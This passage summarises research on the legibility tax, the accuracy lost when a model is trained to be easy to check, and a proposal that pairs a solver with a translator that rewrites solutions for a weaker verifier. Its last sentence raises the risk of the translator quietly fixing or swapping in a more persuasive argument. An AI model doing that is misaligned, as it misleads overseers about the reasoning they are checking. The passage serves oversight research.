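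A model trained to be easy to check as well as correct is less accurate than one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer. The translator has to be faithful to the original, because if it repaired a faulty argument or replaced it with a more persuasive one, the person or critic would no longer be checking the solver's reasoning.
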